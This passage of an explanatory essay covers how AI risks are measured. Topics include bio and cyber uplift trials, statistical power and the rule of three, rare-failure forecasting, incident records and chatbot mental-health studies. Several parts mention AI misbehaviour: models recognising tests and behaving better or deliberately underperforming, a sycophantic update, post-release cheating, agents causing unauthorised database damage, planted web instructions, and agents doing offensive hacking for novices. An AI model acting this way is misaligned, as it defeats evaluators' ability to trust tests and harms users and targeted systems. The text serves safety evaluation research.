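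*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot of hands-on work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular harmless protein, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26 percent of the time.

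Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense in studies like theirs, and that researchers should record in detail how people use AI and where they fail. Close observation was useful while they were preparing the study, when they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is, and notes on ten people can't provide that.

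| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study | Los Alamos pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 153 novices | 57 novices | 10 novices |
| Assignment | Random, one group per person | 10 people alternated; 47 had one condition each | Random, five per group |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | About three days per attempt |
| Outcome | Physical results that staff measured | Answers and code | A protein in bacteria |
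| With AI against without | 5.2% against 6.6% | 4.16 times as accurate | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |

### Was the obstacle in the hands or in the advice?

One explanation for the contrast is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two larger studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

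*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) complicates this explanation. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They concentrated on one part of the DNA task done at a computer, choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to combine.

Of the 60 people in the AI group, 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. This left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate among them was 41 percent. The original records gave a rate of 21 percent, which suggested that most people failed in the lab work, because they counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces,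 and only some of the pieces were right.

Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as the upper limit of the hands-on success rate, since nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice seems to explain a good part of the failure. The researchers found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. The older models also did much worse on poorly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask.

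The newer models give better advice, but that does not show that novices who receive it would succeed more often. The advice is also still far from reliable for a whole project. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan this kind of DNA work from beginning to end. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent. It and the other models rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. Many plans were nearly right but contained an error that an experienced biologist would routinely catch and a novice might well miss.

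### Planning attacks and breaking into computers

Other trials have tried to use tasks closer to a real attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks by an invented attacker with a limited budget. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

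Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Such a strict rule can miss real effects. In the chemical domain, for example, revising a plan with the model improved its practical side, but the improvement did not meet all three criteria.

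The experts also judged the quality of the model's instructions and, depending on the domain, rated 19 to 69 percent of the AI-assisted cases as expert-level or better. The model could therefore give expert-level instruction in biology without materially improving people's biological plans. Testing the model alone would have shown the capability but overstated its effect. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the trial showed no material uplift in any domain.

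Nobody carried out these plans, so their chances of success are the experts' opinions. In cybersecurity, researchers can measure actual success, because people can safely break into computers set up for the purpose. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three complete sequences of attack steps between September 2025 and January 2026. AI's effects on completion rates were mostly not significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder sequences with or without it. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience.

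These results were already out of date when they appeared in May 2026. A month later, the same RAND team reported that AI agents available in April could solve each of the challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The person running the agents needed no knowledge of cybersecurity and did little more than restart stuck processes.

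The follow-up had no control group, but this matters little. Almost nobody had solved the harder challenges in eight hours with the chatbots of 2025, and differences between the people involved could not plausibly explain such a change. The follow-up did not test how the agents would do against a defended network. The target computers were passive, with nobody watching for intruders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders.

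According to METR, four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. That would work only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, while its $1.9 million cost was less than the estimated cost of one leading set of biology test questions. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because reliable filters take months to develop.

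### From the participants to the attackers

Completing a laboratory task falls far short of carrying out an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain everything, avoid attention, and find a way to cause harm with the result.

How much the measured uplift would raise the chance of a real attack depends on those other stages. Suppose an attack has three independent stages and AI makes success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely. If AI doesn't help with the other two stages, a complete attack also becomes 1.4 times as likely. If it helps equally with all three, the factor is 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. But if everyone AI helps in the laboratory still can't buy a material they need, the number of attacks doesn't change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well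 Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The participants also differ from attackers in ways that could push the estimate in either direction. They could not study at home, ask a friend or continue after the eighth week, whereas a determined attacker can do all three and may spend months learning to get more out of a model. But an attacker has to work in secret and will often face the filters that the laboratory trial switched off. In the RAND hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

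Researchers also can't measure whether access to AI would lead more people to attempt a task, because they recruit participants to attempt it. There is a hint that it might in the hacking trial, where novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each sequence. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

A trial can also miss the few people who would succeed only with the model's help. In the example of 10,000 attackers, there are four such people. If researchers drew 77 attackers at random, there would be a 97 percent chance that they included none of the four. The average effect for everyone else would be zero, and the researchers could not tell whom they had missed. Hong and colleagues looked for types of people who benefited more, such as those with higher reasoning scores or more experience with AI. They found none,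 but they could examine only the cell-growing task because too few people succeeded at the others.

### Novices or experts?

Some of the most serious risks may come from people these trials leave out. Unlike a novice, a trained biologist with a laboratory may lack only one of the things an attack requires. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can also ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. On this view, expert uplift matters more than novice uplift, and a trial that finds little benefit for novices provides little evidence about the greatest danger.

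METR wants researchers to start developing trials with experts, including teams working on new kinds of weapon. These trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research could itself be dangerous. No public laboratory trial of AI uplift appears to have tested experts.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) counter in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The laboratory trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices who had only the internet grew cells, a task that people often expect to require in-person training. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks.

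There are also many more novices than experts, so a smaller gain per person can still lead to more successful attacks. Suppose AI raises the success rate of 100 experts from 10 to 12 percent, and that of 20,000 novices from 0.01 to 0.03 percent. AI would then add two successful attacks by experts and four by novices, though the experts' attacks might still do more damage. To compare the two groups, we need to know how many people in each would try and how much harm they could do, which uplift trials don't measure.

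In cybersecurity, the distinction between novices and experts is already becoming less important because a novice can give the whole job to an agent. Laboratory work still needs someone at the bench. A trial that gave novices and trained biologists the same laboratory tasks and current models could show which group gains more. Adding another model to such a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

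## How much data a rare harm requires

Suppose researchers could run a perfect trial of the invented example. They recruit attackers, give the model to a randomly chosen half, and count successful attacks. To detect a rise in the success rate from 0.10 to 0.14 percent, they would need about 117,000 attackers in each group.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant difference if there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, which means that a model with no effect would produce a "significant" result only 5 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the difference typically varies by chance. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84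 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and n is the number of people in each group, the standard error is

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ n)

Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

= 7.84 × 0.002397 ÷ 0.00000016, or about 117,000

With only 10,000 people in each group, the power would be about 13 percent. The result would be significant only if there were roughly ten extra successes, when the true effect is four. Most of the trials that detected the effect would therefore exaggerate it by a factor of two or more.

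For a given risk ratio, the sample needed grows roughly in proportion to the outcome's rarity. If 30 percent of people complete one step of an attack without the model and 42 percent do with it, the risk ratio is again 1.4, but about 250 people per group are enough. This is why trials measure common intermediate outcomes, such as growing cells or breaking into a practice network. Even then, researchers have to guess the success rates in advance, and a bad guess can leave a trial underpowered, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

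*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, acknowledges that evaluators may have to use small samples for practical reasons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that they should aim for at least 95 percent power, which is higher than usual, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the invented example, that would take about 195,000 people per group.

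### The rule of three

Many safety tests produce no harmful event at all. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a harm does not occur in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without the harm.

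A run of 3,000 trials without harm would be unsurprising whether the true rate were zero or one in 10,000, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

Drug regulators rely on the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who had taken an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in this population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. The rule puts an upper bound on the total rate of a harm, but it cannot show how much a drug adds to that rate when the harm also occurs without it.

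### Small rates at large scale

One harm per 10 million conversations is 100 harms per billion. A single user can reasonably ignore a risk that small, but a developer cannot, because people send language models billions of queries a day.

Ordinary tests are far too small to reliably find a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing one. Bounding the rate at one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure, and even that result would be compatible with nearly 100 harms per billion conversations. After only 3,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound is a million harms per billion.

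### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose that the probability of some catastrophe used to be 1 percent a year, and that people disagree about whether a new AI capability has doubled it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99¹⁰ = 90 percent without the doubling

0.98¹⁰ = 82 percent with it

A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.904 if the annual risk is 1 percent and 0.817 if it has doubled to 2 percent, so a quiet decade is weak evidence about whether the risk has doubled. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with a 50 percent probability that it had doubled should lower it to 0.817 ÷ (0.817 + 0.904), or about 47 percent. Getting down to 5 percent would take about 290 quiet years. A catastrophe in any one year would be twice as likely if the risk had doubled, so it would shift the odds toward doubling about as much as 68 quiet years would shift them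 away from it.

A record without catastrophes is much stronger evidence against a prediction of very high risk than against a more moderate one. If someone had forecast a 50 percent chance of catastrophe every year, the probability of ten years without one would have been about one in a thousand. But on its own, a decade without a catastrophe rules out only yearly probabilities above about 26 percent at the 95 percent level. This also assumes that conditions stayed similar throughout the decade, and AI models change within months.

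A record of no harm is even weaker evidence if nobody would have noticed the harm. *Missing data as data* compares two cities with no recorded burglaries, one where 99 percent of residents report that they had no burglary and one where only 10 percent do. The first city's record is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare. Similarly, when a study reports that a drug caused no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

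### When can a developer call a capability absent?

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) counts a capability as absent if the model's success rate p is below a chosen threshold p₀. The statistical test starts from the assumption that p is at least p₀, and rejects it only if the model succeeds so rarely that the assumption becomes implausible.

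With a threshold of 0.1 percent and no successes allowed, this is the rule of three. That version is strict on safe models too. If a model's true rate is 0.01 percent, a tenth of the threshold, it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one success in 3,000 trials. Running more trials and allowing a success or two makes the test fairer without making it more lenient towards dangerous models:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
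|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 97% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, the test takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average.

Testing for many capabilities takes more data. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40 percent. One correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent among the ten tests, so each test needs about 5,300 clean trials instead of 3,000.

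*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against strict corrections of this kind in uplift trials, where the starting assumption is that the model makes no difference and a strict correction can hide a real risk. But in a test for absence, the starting assumption is that the danger exists, so the same correction makes it harder to declare a model safe.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. The threshold also has to account for how many opportunities there are for harm. A success rate just under one in a thousand may be tolerable for an attack that a handful of people attempt, but not for a failure that any of a billion conversations could trigger.

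### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from near misses. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses once may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's elicitation probability. Evaluators can measure it even if no harmful answer has appeared.

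Their method looks at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. They first convert each probability p to a score, s = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above s falls roughly along a straight line:

log(share above s) ≈ as + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst request among 90,000, they find the score at which the share is one in 90,000.

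The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this imprecise can still distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of every harmful answer would have required sampling many answers to each request.

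Repeated sampling can reveal harmful responses that a single answer misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model gave one answer per request, using its most likely word at each step, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful response. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 percent got at least one.

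They then used a technique called importance sampling to estimate such probabilities from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more readily, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version, it counts as one thousandth of an answer. This method can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and the result applies only to one wording of a request. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

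In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event from the model's answers alone, by splitting the event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and so on for four stages, the probability of reaching the last stage is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. At each stage they generate new prompts similar to the ones that reached it, so they don't have to wait for the rare event to occur by chance. They used this method to study models that produce uncontrollably long or repetitive text. They warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because their prompts come from an artificial distribution.

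All these methods depend on the test inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A forecast can fail if the worst real prompts belong to a rare kind that is missing from the test set. A better forecasting formula cannot fix this, because the test set contains no information about those prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models so that their worst cases followed the line more closely, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They tested this only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

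OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) avoids artificial prompts by replaying recent user conversations with a new model and counting the bad responses. Its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst error for GPT-5.4 was for one kind of cheating, which was 21 times as common after release as predicted, mostly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough. Overall, the forecasts were not significantly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed a lot. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

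### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose that evaluators run 100 tasks 30 times each and see no failure. If all 3,000 runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. But if each task either always triggers the failure or never does, repeating the tasks adds no information, so there are effectively only 100 trials and the upper bound is 3 percent.

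Real models seem to be somewhere in between. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models simulated office tasks, such as changing customer records, and checked the database for unauthorised damage after each of 2,128 runs. No task led to damage every time. When a task sometimes led one of the first four models to cause damage, a single run missed it 80 percent of the time. Repeating a task is therefore useful, but less so than adding new ones. In one part of the data, Khurdi estimated a correlation of 0.21 between runs of the same task, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Under the statistical model used for that estimate, the same correlation would raise the bound in the 100-task example from 0.1 to about 0.35 percent.

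When a dangerous task has several steps, the amount of data required also depends on whether the AI agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four steps. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is only 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row.

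Even those figures assume that the steps don't share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two steps 10 percent of the time. If the successes are independent, it completes both on a first try 1 percent of the time. But if both depend on whether it starts with the right plan, it may complete both 10 percent of the time. Testing each step separately would show 10 percent in either case. Similarly, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that if several safeguards use the same underlying model, one flaw in it can make them all fail together.

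### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

More trials cannot make up for tests that fail to bring out what a model can do. If a model fails 3,000 times because it lacks a suitable tool, the rule of three bounds only its success rate without that tool. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to know whether testers have brought out a model's full ability. For misuse, testers only have to elicit more from the model than attackers can, which is easier if testers can retrain the model and attackers cannot. The UK AI Security Institute advises having less confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when its test results are closer to the danger threshold, because a small improvement in elicitation could then be enough to cross it.

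A model may also recognise a test and behave better, or deliberately do worse, than it would in real use. Thousands of trials may then show no harm for that one reason, and so be weak evidence of what happens after release. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100 percent of the time. It gave that label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

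Tests that replay ordinary conversations are hard for a model to recognise as tests, but they contain few of the inputs that cause rare failures. OpenAI therefore also builds difficult tests from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests look realistic and concentrate on serious failures, but they over-represent the kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

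## Evidence from incidents and everyday use

Once a company has released a model, researchers can study real users and victims, and may find harms that nobody thought to test for. But people choose for themselves whether to use the model, and most public records of harm begin with a news story.

### What an incident record leaves out

The nonprofit AI Incident Database is the most comprehensive collection of such stories. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counts more than 1,200 incidents, including some near misses, collected since the database launched in November 2020. Editors added 279 of them in the first months of 2025.

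The incident count is not adjusted for how much AI is used. It could rise because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists took more interest. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly with model capabilities", since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. The incidents show that simple systems can hurt people, but showing a weak correlation would also require knowing how much each kind of system is used. If simple systems make a hundred times as many decisions as advanced ones, they could cause more incidents even if each decision were far safer.

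Hoffmann also warns that the database contains too many attention-grabbing cases because journalists choose what to report. Suppose 14 of 10,000 attackers with the model from the running example succeed, compared with 10 of 10,000 similar attackers without it. If reporters cover 90% of the successes that involve AI and 30% of the others, the public record will contain about 13 successes with AI and 3 without. The risk ratio will appear to be 4.2, although it is actually 1.4. Even if the model were useless and 10 attackers succeeded in each group, the ratio would appear to be 3. A database devoted to AI incidents leaves out attacks without AI, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio.

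Other harms never become news stories. One of Hoffmann's examples is the effect of AI companions on human relationships, which builds up slowly and rarely produces an event to report.

Press coverage of chatbots and mental health has the opposite bias. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* analysed 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises. The articles concentrated on suicides and hospital stays, and frequently blamed the chatbot despite limited evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of this kind of coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Those relatives and clinicians may well be right, but reporters are unlikely to write about a chatbot user who died and whose family saw no connection, or about someone who felt less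 desperate after talking to a chatbot.

Investigators who rely on public records also rarely know what the AI system did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. If an agent leaks private data, the cause may be poor training, malicious instructions planted on a web page, or a misunderstanding of the user's request. Each cause needs a different fix, but a news story about the leak may be consistent with all three. Sometimes even the developer is unsure. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it.

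A well-documented incident can still show that a kind of harm is possible and how it came about. For chatbots and suicide, it is harder to work out how many of the deaths would have happened anyway.

### The deaths to expect if chatbots do nothing

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis in a given week. The last column below applies those shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users the company reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, assuming the shares have not changed.

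| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

Some people belong in more than one row or in none. Suppose 0.05 percent of users discuss suicidal plans, and an automated filter catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145 percent of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and about seven in ten of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly alter its estimates.

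Even the exact share of users in crisis would not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's crisis worse. A product with so many users will have many in crisis, whatever its effect on them.

The same is true of deaths. The World Health Organization's latest global estimates are for 2021. They put the suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people per year, adjusted for age, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users died at that rate, the expected number of suicides among them each year would be

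1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = about 107,000,

or more than 290 a day. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* adds that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies, which would mean over two million attempts a year.

The true figure could be well above or below 107,000, because suicide rates differ by country, age and sex, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world. But it would be small only if those users were very unusual. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in the last week of their lives, and some would have told it how they felt. Reporters could therefore find many distressing final conversations even if no chatbot had ever contributed to a death.

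A real effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1 percent, it would cause about 1,070 more deaths a year. The global rate also fell by about 1 percent between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9, before ChatGPT existed.

The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes a proposed US ban on chatbots for minors, argues that if chatbots were a meaningful driver of adolescent suicide, the rate should have risen as chatbots spread, and it did not. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but a decline in other causes could hide a small one. A national rate also can't show whether the teenagers who died had used chatbots.

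Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. The think tank notes that about half of Americans with a diagnosable mental health condition never seek professional help. In a three-week trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, depressive symptoms fell significantly among ChatGPT users compared with people who received nothing, although some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better. If chatbots prevented as many suicides as they caused, a count of deaths would not show either effect.

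### Which came first

Suicide is too rare for most surveys and trials to measure, so researchers usually study depression and loneliness instead. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32.0 percent had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9 percent of the others. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of these symptoms (95 percent interval 1.15 to 1.46).

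Depression and chatbot use can be correlated without AI harming anyone. Losing a job may make someone depressed and also give them more time for chatbots. Job loss is then a confounder, which researchers can adjust for if they record it. Depression may also come first and lead someone to confide in a chatbot. This is reverse causation, and adjusting for income or age will not remove it. Perlis and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether the depression or the AI use came first, and they write that their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading to more AI use.

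Several of Bradford Hill's viewpoints are little help in choosing between these explanations. The association is weak, with a risk of 32.0 percent against 25.9, a ratio of 1.24. A strong enough confounder could account for all of it by being only about a quarter more common among daily users. The association is fairly specific, since it held for personal use of AI but not for use at work or school. Intimate conversations might be harmful, but a depressed person looking for comfort would also count as a personal user. There was also no clear gradient at the top of the range, since people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users on a 27-point depression scale, while those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher.

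Temporality and experiment are better at separating causal from non-causal links. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) checked the order of events by imitating a randomised trial with data from repeated surveys in 2024 and early 2025. The study weighted the data to make frequent and infrequent users more comparable, then compared their depression scores at follow-up. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The interval excludes an average rise of one point, the gap found for daily users in the other survey, though "frequent" here meant only several times a week. A bigger weakness is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants completed the follow-up, and people whose depression had become severe may have been the least likely to do so.

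Loneliness seems to come before chatbot use at least sometimes. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use did predict more loneliness. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and because the result depends on the measure used, it only weakly supports either direction. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study of adolescents in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

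People who use chatbots as companions are a more worrying group than AI users in general. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later, but it did have an indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others and had lower well-being. These indirect effects were tiny, between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey also measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so people who already felt worse may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the chatbot.

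### What happens when researchers decide who uses AI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four.

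That last result is open to the same doubts as the surveys, because the trial did not assign the amount of use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using one but couldn't estimate the effect of having one at all. At the global suicide rate, the expected number of suicides among 981 people in four weeks is about 0.007, so the trial could not have detected even a tenfold increase.

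*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a trial published in November 2026, does compare use with abstinence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, chosen at random. This resembles the test Hill valued most, removing the suspected cause. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did (p = 0.03), about enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. Participants also saw more people, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

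The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the trial shows that AI can make people slightly lonelier without any intimate conversation. Oddly, the benefit of stopping was no larger for people who had used AI more each day, but it was larger for those who had held an account longer. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and may have expected to feel less lonely, although the control group's one-day break was meant to reduce that problem. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations. But by then 76 percent of the two-week group and only 66 percent of the control group were still answering questions, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

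*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) treats 30 chatbot removals on AI companion platforms as natural experiments, including OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and compares expressions of distress in online communities around each one. Companies choose the date for their own reasons, so a user's mood that week can't have caused the removal. This largely avoids reverse causation, but only for the effect of losing a companion. It doesn't show whether the chatbot had been helping users or isolating them, because someone might grieve in either case.

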